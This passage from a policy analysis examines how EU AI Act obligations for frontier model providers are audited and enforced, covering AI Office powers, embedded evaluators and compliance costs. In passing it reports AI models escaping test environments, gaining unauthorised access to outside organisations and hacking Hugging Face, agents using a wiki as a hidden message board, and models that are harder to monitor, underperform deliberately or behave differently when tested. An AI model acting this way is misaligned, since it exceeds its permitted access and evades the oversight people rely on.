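The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, describes a more limited role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which covers practices among member firms, lists three purposes for outside assessment: checking the company's own work, testing its safety claims with different methods, and supplying skills and staff the company lacks.

The nearest thing to an audit in this scheme is a "holistic review", in which outsiders check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. If a company concluded that its model cannot meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, reviewers would look for weak steps in the argument, such as a test of general biology presented as a test of weapon-making. But a review of the documents could miss an unfavourable test that the company had left out. An auditor with access to the test logs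 would be more likely to find it.

The Forum's report expressly excludes broader AI auditing and assessments of legal compliance, so the industry's main guidance on outside assessment does not help a Signatory decide when external assurance is "appropriate" under Measure 8.1. The exclusion limits the report's subject and is not evidence that the member firms oppose audits.

The Forum also stresses that companies should choose the timing and depth of an assessment according to the model and its risks. This makes sense for expensive technical tests, since repeating all of them for every small update would waste scarce expertise. It is less convincing for checks on whether a company keeps its promises, because a company that had ignored its own Framework would have an incentive to decide that it did not need an outside review that year.

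An audit can show that the company ran a good test and then ignored the result. However, an auditor who only checks procedures might overlook that a test was badly designed, which the kind of review the Forum describes can show.

### Lessons from audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies pay the auditors, who check compliance with duties such as assessing and reducing the risks that the services create. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits, and the platforms published the reports in late 2024. The auditors found that platforms had met some obligations but not others.

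Critics complained that the auditors had no agreed criteria for the vaguer duties. The law requires platforms to reduce serious risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but does not specify how much reduction is enough, so two careful auditors could examine the same measures against election disinformation and reach opposite conclusions. If the auditor adopts the platform's own definition of "effective", the audit shows only that the platform met a target it set itself.

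The Code would cause the same difficulty for auditors of AI companies, though only for some of its requirements:

| Question for the auditor | Evidence | Is there a clear criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company report a serious cyber breach within five days? | Incident logs, internal messages, date of the report | Yes, once the date of awareness is settled |
| Does the register list every copy of the unreleased parameters? | The register, searches of storage systems | Yes |
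| Can staff safely challenge a risky decision? | Interviews, anonymous surveys, records of complaints | Partly, because the Code gives only examples |
| Did the company set its risk tiers at an acceptable level? | The Framework, test results, risk estimates | No |

The platform audits show that lawmakers can require large technology companies to open confidential records to outsiders every year, and that accounting firms will do the audits. They leave open whether those firms could judge a test of a model's ability to help build biological weapons, or detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists for such questions.

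A yearly review of a platform's moderation decisions is useful because the platform runs continuously, but much of the harm from a dangerous new model could occur before the next audit. The platform audits are therefore a better example of how to check incident reporting and governance than of how to decide whether a model is ready for launch.

The Digital Services Act makes its audits compulsory, while a model provider can decide whether to commission an audit, what it covers and when it ends. An auditor who finds a problem outside the agreed scope may have no right to pursue it. A voluntary audit should therefore let the auditor widen the scope when the evidence calls for it, and the report should say if the company refused to allow this.

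### Evaluators inside the company

A more ambitious idea is "embedded evaluation", which the European Commission defines as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could both test models and examine how the company makes decisions.

Company leaders have publicly supported the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 welcomed their calls for it and linked to posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

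The letter's first condition is independence from the AI companies, including full control over what the evaluators write. It sets four others:

- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and speak directly to the company's board. Companies could redact sensitive details, but only through a process with a time limit.
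- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they report them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

The last condition could make a large difference, because a visiting evaluator has to ask for documents and may not know which ones exist. An embedded evaluator could notice in a meeting that two teams disagree about a test result and ask both to explain. An embedded evaluator could also study models that the company uses internally and never releases.

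Long-term access also increases the risk of capture, in which evaluators gradually come to share the company's interests or outlook. People who work together every day become friends, and an evaluator may hope for a job at the company or hesitate to embarrass colleagues. If evaluators helped to design a safeguard, reporting later that it had failed would also mean criticizing their own work.

Regularly rotating evaluators would help, but each new one has to learn the company's systems. If that takes three months, a six-month stay leaves only half the time for useful work. A two-year stay leaves seven-eighths, but gives personal ties much longer to develop. Companies could stagger the terms so that an experienced evaluator always overlaps with a newcomer who has no such ties.

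Embedded evaluators are probably worth the risk if other people review their conclusions. The embedded team could collect evidence and run tests, while a separate team with little contact with the company decided what the evidence showed. The second team would have less context, so it should be able to question the first. Using two teams would cost more, but the result would not depend solely on people who are close to the company or on people who know little about it.

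Public officials are another possibility. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The companies would not pay these officials' salaries, but daily contact and the hope of a better-paid job could still influence them. The EU would also need to find enough people with the right skills.

The AI Office plans an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. In a call of 27 November 2026, it invited experts to propose how such evaluations should work, and it will use the proposals to select participants. The questions include what extra qualifications evaluators need, how long they should stay and when a company may redact a report. The Office also asks whether evaluators should have public qualification tiers and whether a regulator should assign them. Cooling-off periods and rotation may also come up.

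The Code does not mention embedded evaluators, and a workshop cannot add a duty to it. But the Code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, and the Office wants expert views on the "state of the art" in embedded evaluation. If several leading companies adopted embedded evaluation and the Office concluded that it revealed risks shorter tests miss, a Signatory with similarly dangerous models would find it harder to argue that a few weeks of interface access were enough.

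## How does the AI Office check compliance itself?

The AI Office mostly asks providers for documents and judges what they send. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to test models, and the Commission can order changes to a model, take it off the market or fine its provider. As of 6 December, there was no public record of the Commission using any of these powers except requesting information.

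Article 88, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce Chapter V, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers, for instance if they are investigating a recruitment tool and need to know more about the model inside it.

### Four powers

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Main safeguards for the provider |
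|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs documents or information to check compliance | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The provider's information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | The Commission must specify the access it needs, and the provider can object to outside experts |
| Require measures (Article 93) | The provider must do more to comply, or an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | The provider gets reasons and a hearing, and can offer commitments of its own |
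| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules, gave a deficient reply, refused access or ignored a required measure | The provider can answer preliminary findings and go to court |

A provider that ignores an information request risks a fine for that alone, as Stan notes. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, however, the Commission sends a second request before it fines anyone for not answering. The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term also used in EU competition law. Under that law, a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it can be fined for not answering only after a formal decision. The AI Act does not make this distinction, so a provider that ignores the first request is relying on the Commission to send a second one before imposing a fine.

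The Commission can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance, but only after the provider's information has proved insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks only in models in the higher tier. Outside experts can do the testing on its behalf.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Future of Life Institute's summary of the article lists no such condition for the harsher steps of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary and proportionate. Except in urgent cases, it must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

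The Commission usually holds a "structured dialogue" with the provider before ordering measures, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The provider can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

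The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Future of Life Institute argues that the Commission can probably also fine providers for breaching more procedural duties, such as the duty to notify it about a model above the compute threshold.

### What the Commission can ask to see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. It lists kinds of access the Commission may request but does not prescribe one method for every case. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the parts of the model covered and the time limit.

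The Commission can ask for access to the model's parameters, its source code and the machines that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while the model is running. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, which is well beyond what most outside evaluators have received. The regulation does not specify whether the parameters must stay on the provider's servers, so the Commission will have to settle this in each decision.

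The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, which keeps the test questions secret. However, if a model escaped during the evaluation, missing logs would make it harder to find out what happened. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging switched off only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation, so the Commission could keep its own logs and leave the provider's security alarms on.

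When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers, including the evaluated company's competitors, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert.

The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, buy their services through public procurement or appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

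Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the provider preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to answer. It can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file under confidentiality rules.

The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, even before opening proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

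The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). An information request or another investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A company that ran a poor evaluation in December 2026 could therefore have to defend it in 2036, so it has good reason to keep complete test records.

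### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a member.

Panel members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They must publish declarations of interest and may not take instructions from anyone.

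These rules may allow some indirect ties. For example, Marius Hobbhahn is a member and co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Members serve in a personal capacity, and it is unclear from the quoted rule whether a contract between a provider and a member's organisation would count. Public declarations at least let others see such connections.

The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. If all 60 members vote, at least 31 must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

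A third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Office can refuse.

The panel appears to have issued no qualified alerts so far. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions only a special meeting on 9 October. Members discussed models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. An alert about the summer's incidents would have added little, because the Commission was already asking about them. Alerts should be more useful when the Office has missed a danger or is reluctant to act.

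### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives this date, and Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give a later date, perhaps because the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing on 1 September (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

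One of the two sets of requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that these included companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had ignored informal questions.

The other strand concerned safety and security. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies protected models from theft by people or AI systems, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored released models.

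These questions are useful because the Code leaves much to the provider's judgement. If one provider gives evaluators five days and another gives them 30, the Office can ask the first to explain the difference. The Office could also use the answers to see where it most needs to publish guidance.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

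*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By 12 October, Virkkunen had publicly named both companies and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

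In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor. If a company can no longer tell from a model's reasoning traces what the model is trying to do, the Office would need to know what other safeguards the company relies on.

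*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any formal evaluation under Article 92, any required measures or any fine.

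The closest thing to an official EU test came from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. These tests could give the AI Office useful evidence, but they are not an evaluation under Article 92.

The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests, and some lawyers doubt that it does.

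The Commission has at least two possible answers. First, the exemption covers work done before release, so it would be a much weaker defence for a test of a model already on sale. One of the OpenAI models involved was Sol, which Stan (2026) calls the company's flagship in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. A company that already has a systemic-risk model on the market could therefore have failed to assess a known risk, even if the harm occurred during a test. A court would still have to decide how far that duty extends to work on unreleased models.

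Late reporting could be easier to prove. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. The AI Office would need OpenAI's internal records to determine whether the report was late.

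### What a small office can verify

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. The figures may refer to different groups or dates, but the team is small either way.

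A rough calculation shows what it could do. Assume, as before, that providers need 120 outside evaluations a year. If the Office repeated each one with three people working for 20 business days, it would need

120 × 3 × 20 = 7,200 working days

Thirty-six people who each work 220 days a year have 7,920 working days in total. Repeating the tests would take about 91% of that time, leaving about 9% for all other work, including reading Model Reports and investigating incidents. The Office therefore has to choose a few models and tests to examine closely.

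The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, can call on ENISA and the scientific panel, and has sought contractors through a tender for evaluation tools. But it still needs enough skilled staff of its own to choose the right tests and notice when a contractor has done poor work.

Extra staff would not solve every problem, because some evidence exists only inside the company:

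| Question | What the AI Office can check itself | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Has the provider published its training summary? | Whether the summary exists and follows the template | Records, to check that it is accurate |
| Do the safeguards work? | The released version, through an ordinary account | Details of hidden filters and monitoring |
| What can the model do without safeguards? | Its performance in the Office's own tests | A version with few safeguards |
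| Did the company test the model it later sold? | Little, from outside | Version records and test logs |
| How much compute did training take? | A rough estimate, if enough is public | Records of chips and training runs |
| When did staff learn of an incident? | Public reports and tips from insiders | Internal messages and logs |

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no power to search a company's offices without warning. A provider could therefore leave a damaging test out of its reply, and the Office might never know the test existed. The threat of a fine for incomplete information deters such omissions only if someone can discover them.

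Tips matter because they can reveal problems that a provider's reports and tests don't show. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An engineer could report that managers had removed a result from a Model Report, and the Office could then request the file containing that result. Companies using the model might notice failures that the provider's tests missed.

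### Proving a breach without a fixed test

Suppose a company tests whether its coding model can break into networks. It gives the model one attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 12%. The AI Office runs the same tasks with better tools and ten attempts each, and the model succeeds at 55% of them.

The gap does not by itself prove a breach. The AI Office would have to show that the company could have used the better method when it ran its own test. A technique published six months later should not count. The Office would also have to show that the gap mattered, for instance because 55% would have put the model in a higher risk tier.

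The AI Office could use published research, guidance from the evaluation institutes and other companies' Model Reports to show which methods were available. Competitors' reports contain business secrets, but the procedural rules would let the accused company's outside experts examine them. The company's own records could also help, since an email rejecting a better test as too expensive would be much stronger evidence than an expert's later opinion that the test the company used was weak.

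The AI Office doesn't always have to establish exactly what the state of the art is. If most comparable providers already give models several attempts and suitable tools when testing them, a company that does neither falls below ordinary best practice, and therefore below the Code's higher standard. The hardest cases would be those where a company uses the same method as everyone else but a few researchers have developed a better one.

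Breaching the Code does not automatically breach the Act. The Commission would have to show that the weak test breached the duty in Article 55 to use standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. The company could reply that it cannot be punished for failing to follow protocols that did not exist. The Commission could answer that the lack of a standard did not excuse ignoring well-known methods, and that the industry could tell from the Code what to expect. The Commission's argument is stronger against a Signatory, although other providers could also have read the Code and the published research.

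EU courts usually give the Commission some freedom in complex technical judgements, but they check its evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must examine whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. The Court can also cancel, reduce or increase fines under the AI Act. The AI Office should therefore keep its own test logs, have a second team reproduce important results and record why it rejected a company's explanation.

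Data protection law shows that regulators can enforce a standard that changes with technology. It requires companies to take the state of the art into account when they protect personal data. In 2020 Britain's regulator fined British Airways £20 million over a breach that affected more than 400,000 people. The regulator cited protections that were available at the time, including some in software the airline already used. The reasoning would be similar for AI, although it is harder to prove that a company's tests brought out too little of a new model's ability than that a company missed a well-known security measure.

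The Commission may prefer to begin with simpler breaches, such as a misleading reply or a refusal to give access. It could also accept binding commitments. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic might promise to cut off internet access during dangerous tests and let an outsider check the barriers. The Commission could verify this much more easily than it could judge whether a risk assessment was "state of the art", and it could reopen proceedings if the company broke its promise. But if a case ended with commitments, no court would rule on what Article 55 requires, and other providers would still have to work that out for themselves.

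## How does the state of these tools affect a provider's ability to comply?

A provider can meet its documentation, incident-reporting and security duties largely with existing tools. But it has to devise much of the testing for loss of control and harmful manipulation itself, and then persuade the AI Office that the tests are good enough. Large companies can afford this, but a small company that crosses the systemic-risk threshold could see its compliance costs rise from tens of thousands of euros to about a million.

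### Which duties have usable tools?

In the table, "strong" means a provider can follow an existing form, rule or standard. "Moderate" means tests work but experts disagree about how to run or interpret them, and "weak" means there is no accepted method.

| Duty | What a provider can use | Support | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and training-data summary | Model Documentation Form, AI Office template | Strong | The provider mostly writes down facts it already has |
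| Incident reporting | Deadlines and required contents in the Code | Strong | Dates are easy to check, though some incidents are hard to classify |
| Cybersecurity | ISO/IEC 27000 standards, experienced reviewers | Strong | Other industries have long protected valuable data |
| Internal responsibilities | The Commission's October 2026 checklist | Strong | Banks and other high-risk industries offer models to copy |
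| Tests for cyber offence | Simulated networks, agent tasks | Moderate | Results are clear, but may not hold against live defenders |
| Tests for biological risk | Knowledge tests, uplift studies | Moderate | Companies use different baselines, and tests of safeguards vary |
| Tests for manipulation | Simulated persuasion | Weak | Persuading one AI or one person reveals little about whole populations |
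| Tests for loss of control | Propensity tests, time horizons | Weak | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Deciding whether a risk is acceptable | Risk tiers that the company sets itself | Weak | Science cannot settle how much harm people should accept |

Even tools with strong ratings have limits. A company cannot fill in a form with facts it never recorded, such as how much electricity a training run used. Ordinary security standards deal with human intruders and dishonest staff, and offer less help against a model that tries to break out of its test environment.

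Incident reporting also involves more work than meeting the first deadline. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If a breach takes ten weeks to resolve, the company sends four reports in all. Staff who know the rules can do this without any new science.

The biological rating might be higher if companies used their best method, human uplift trials. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence up to June 2026. None of the companies had run these trials on the flagship models in the index. Without them, a company has to use tests of the model alone to guess how much the model would help a beginner.

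### What companies have promised so far

Full Model Reports are not public, so researchers mostly compare the safety frameworks that companies publish.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' frameworks with the Code's measures on safeguards and security, but found no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. Google DeepMind's named general security levels but not the specific protections needed to reach them, and xAI's did not clearly link its safeguards to its risk thresholds.

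By June 2026 Google DeepMind had added manipulation, misaligned models and internal use to its framework, and Meta had described its threat scenarios in more detail. The three Chinese companies still had not published a framework. At xAI, crossing a threshold still triggered no set procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for every criterion would score 54% (the "peer ceiling").

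The ceiling helps to separate two reasons for low scores. For governance, such as who can stop a release, the ceiling was 75% and the median only 20%, so most companies could improve greatly by copying one another. For analysing and evaluating risk, even the ceiling was 39%, which suggests that some of the necessary methods do not exist yet. Safeguards against loss of control were especially weak, with companies mostly describing research they hoped to do.

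Stelling and colleagues based these scores on whether a company had made a written commitment, so they do not measure compliance with the Code. A company could score well and break its promises, or score poorly despite good practices that it never published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are still limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

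The Institute's 2026 index gives little evidence that companies that signed the Code are more careful than those that didn't. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, came last with a score of 0.33 and had no published framework. Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth with 1.32. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places, but all three had safety frameworks before the Code existed.

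Mistral's grade does not show that the company broke the law. The index covers matters outside the Code, such as military use, and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey. Mistral may also have sent the AI Office a framework it has not published.

### Do Signatories disclose more?

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 language models for use in German public administration. One part of the benchmark measures how much providers publish about their models, using 21 questions worth up to two points each. All but one of the questions come from the Code's documentation requirements. Models from Signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, and the others averaged 26.3.

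On the remaining question, providers earned two points for having signed the Code. Without that question, Signatories would average 25.6 out of 40 and the others would still average 26.3, turning the Signatories' 1.3-point lead into a 0.7-point deficit.

The 18 Signatory models also came from only four companies: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company tends to document all its models similarly, so these are closer to four cases than to 18. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, date from 2024, before the Code existed. Models that old do not have to comply with the Act until August 2027.

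The type of business probably explains some of the differences between signatories and other providers. Signatories scored 63% on explaining how people may use their models, compared with 47% for the others. They did worse on training data (45% against 51%) and on computing and energy (6% against 17%). Dalerci and colleagues point out that companies selling access to a model need terms of use, while those publishing a model's parameters usually describe its architecture in the process.

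Finally, the benchmark counts only public information. A Signatory could fill in every line of the documentation form for the AI Office, publish none of it and score badly. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to track how companies' documentation changed after they signed and compare this with changes at similar companies that did not sign.

Apertus 70B, an open model that Swiss AI designed with the AI Act in mind, received the highest score, 38. Swiss AI is a smaller developer and was not among the Signatories, so a provider evidently doesn't have to be large or have signed to produce good documentation.

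### What compliance might cost

The most detailed cost estimate is old. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) predates the final Act and assumes the stricter rules that the European Parliament wanted at the time. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the systemic-risk threshold, its figures add up as follows:

€483,000 (internal evaluation) + €138,000 (external evaluation) + €360,000 (documentation and quality management) ≈ €981,000

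For a model ten times as large, the total is about €1.4 million. The Future Society used these figures to argue for stricter rules, so it had an interest in showing that compliance is cheap, but it made some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries.

The amount for external evaluation looks too low for the Code. If three evaluators each spent 20 business days on each of the four specified risks, they would work 240 days in total. At the lower of the two salaries in the analysis, €200,000 for a year of 220 working days, their pay alone would come to about €218,000.

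The Future Society put the total cost of compliance at 0.42% of the investment in a model at the threshold. That investment came to €234 million because it included chips and other hardware. The European Commission cited an estimate in 2024 that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros. If training costs €50 million, the same compliance work would cost about 2% of that.

Compliance costs much less below the threshold. The analysis cites a Commission estimate of €20,000 to €30,000 for the technical documentation of a high-risk system. Documentation for a general-purpose model might cost somewhat more, and the provider must also pay for a copyright policy and a training summary.

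Three invented companies show what these figures could mean. Alder and Birch are large developers with the same turnover, but Alder has signed the Code and Birch has refused to. Cedar is a small European company whose newest model is just below the threshold.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar, below the threshold | Cedar, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly turnover | €20 billion | €20 billion | €50 million | €50 million |
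| Estimated cost per model | €1.4 million | €1.4 million, plus a comparison with the Code | €20,000 to €30,000 | €1 million |
| Cost as a share of turnover | 0.007% | Slightly more | About 0.05% | 2% |
| Maximum fine | €600 million (3%) | €600 million (3%) | €15 million (30%) | €15 million (30%) |

### Alder, the large Signatory

Alder can use the Code's forms and procedures, hire security reviewers and keep several evaluators under contract. If it releases three large models a year, the estimated cost is €4.2 million, or 0.02% of its turnover. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be only 0.1% of turnover, and a delayed launch could cost far more.

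Alder's hardest task is to invent tests that it can defend. For manipulation, it might recruit 2,000 volunteers and measure whether a conversation with the model changes their minds about a harmless local issue. It could then set a risk tier at "more persuasive than a trained human campaigner". However, the study would not show how the model could affect a national election over several months, and Alder could not ethically run that experiment. Alder would have to explain in its Model Report how it inferred the election risk from the study's results.

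Alder's own promises expose it to legal risk. If its framework requires a second team to repeat every cyber test and the team skips one, the AI Office can point to a clear failure. A vaguer promise to repeat tests "as appropriate" would be safer for Alder but less useful to everyone else. A California law that Stelling and colleagues describe creates the same incentive to be vague, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The Code limits this incentive by requiring measurable risk tiers for the four specified risks.

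### Birch, the large company that refused

Birch can use nearly all the same forms, tests and evaluators as Alder, since they are available without signing the Code. It must also compare its measures with the Code and justify the differences. ALLAI, a civil society group that took part in the drafting, expects in its assessment *GPAI Code of Practice* that non-signatories will also need independent evaluations and extensive documentation.

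No published figure gives the cost of the comparison with the Code. Three people working on it for three months at €200,000 a year each would cost €150,000, which would not change Birch's finances. Showing that a different method works as well as the Code's is harder.

Suppose a provider called Birch does not want to give outsiders a version of its model without safeguards, and proposes to use a separate internal team instead. To show that this is just as good, Birch could have both the team and outside evaluators test an older model, but that would mean giving outsiders the kind of access it wanted to avoid. If the outsiders found 20 serious weaknesses and the internal team found only eight of them, the proposal would look weak.

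Birch can argue that good internal tests satisfy Article 55 and that the AI Office cannot fault it for missing a voluntary commitment, an argument Alder has given up in practice. Birch would still have to show that its tests were good. If it lost, the Commission would have to take commitments under a code into account when setting a fine, as Article 101 requires, and Birch would have none to cite.

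### Cedar, the small company near the threshold

Cedar has used 8 × 10^24 operations to train its model. For now it has only the four basic duties in Article 53. Templates cover much of the work of meeting these duties, and Apertus shows that a small developer can do it well.

Another 2 × 10^24 operations of training would take the model to the threshold. Cedar would then have two weeks to notify the Commission and would have to carry out the same kinds of evaluation as Alder. It should track its computing use closely and look for evaluators before it starts the extra training. Mätzler reports that the AI Office's first information requests show it expects providers to have already checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk.

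Cedar could start from METR's (2025) example of a Safety and Security Framework, which anyone may copy and adapt. The example draws mainly on the Code, although METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. Free software can run many of the standard tests. But Cedar still needs people who can judge whether a biological test is good, and the few qualified evaluators may already have contracts with companies like Alder.

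According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Signatories must also keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years, which is longer than many start-ups survive.

Cedar could argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, or it could stop training below the threshold. Stopping would save about €950,000 in compliance costs, but the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk. If extra training would make the model much more useful, Cedar would have built a worse product because of the rule, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

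As computing gets cheaper, more companies like Cedar will cross a fixed threshold. The Commission could reduce the problem by raising the threshold, though ALLAI warns that more efficient training can make smaller models dangerous too. Subsidising evaluations for small firms would keep the protection, but taxpayers or larger companies would have to pay.

### Open-weight models

If Cedar published its model's parameters, it might qualify for the Act's open-source exemption while the model stayed below the threshold. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines list "lack of monetisation" among the conditions, so Cedar would have to check whether the way it earns money from the model is compatible with the exemption.

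Above the threshold, releasing a model openly changes which tools work. Outsiders can study the model cheaply after release, so Cedar would probably learn more about it than a company that gives access only to a few chosen evaluators. But Cedar cannot see how most people use the model, and it cannot close an attacker's account or take back copies that people have downloaded.

Pre-release tests therefore matter more for an open model, because Cedar cannot correct a mistake by adding a filter later. Cedar should test the model after retraining and leave a wider safety margin for techniques nobody has tried yet, although existing methods give it no good way to calculate that margin.

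Dalerci and colleagues found that companies that adapt open models usually describe their own changes but not the original model's training data or computing use. One such model received the benchmark's lowest score, 18. These gaps do not necessarily breach the Act, because it has lighter rules for companies that modify models.

### Should duties wait for better methods?

*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Meta declined to sign the Code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Companies that object to the rules can point out that they may learn only after launch whether the AI Office accepts their tests, and that standards may not arrive before 2030.

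The objection is stronger on uncertainty than on cost. Even high estimates put the cost of compliance at a tiny share of a large developer's turnover, and 21 companies have voluntarily signed the whole Code. For a company like Cedar, cost is also a serious objection. But missing methods cannot excuse every gap. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit, which other industries have practised for decades.

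Civil society groups, conversely, worry that vague rules let companies assess their own compliance. ALLAI objects that commercial companies decide which systemic risks are acceptable, and that the Code largely turns the leading developers' existing practices into rules. Company frameworks support this criticism. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and several measured their risk against competitors' models. In the 2026 index, the experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally.

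ALLAI goes too far when it argues that every systemic risk is unacceptable. No test can prove that a risk is zero, so a company could never show that it had met such a rule. ALLAI also proposes that companies explain what public benefit justifies a release despite its risks. This is more practical, because it would give the AI Office something to question even where the tests are poor.

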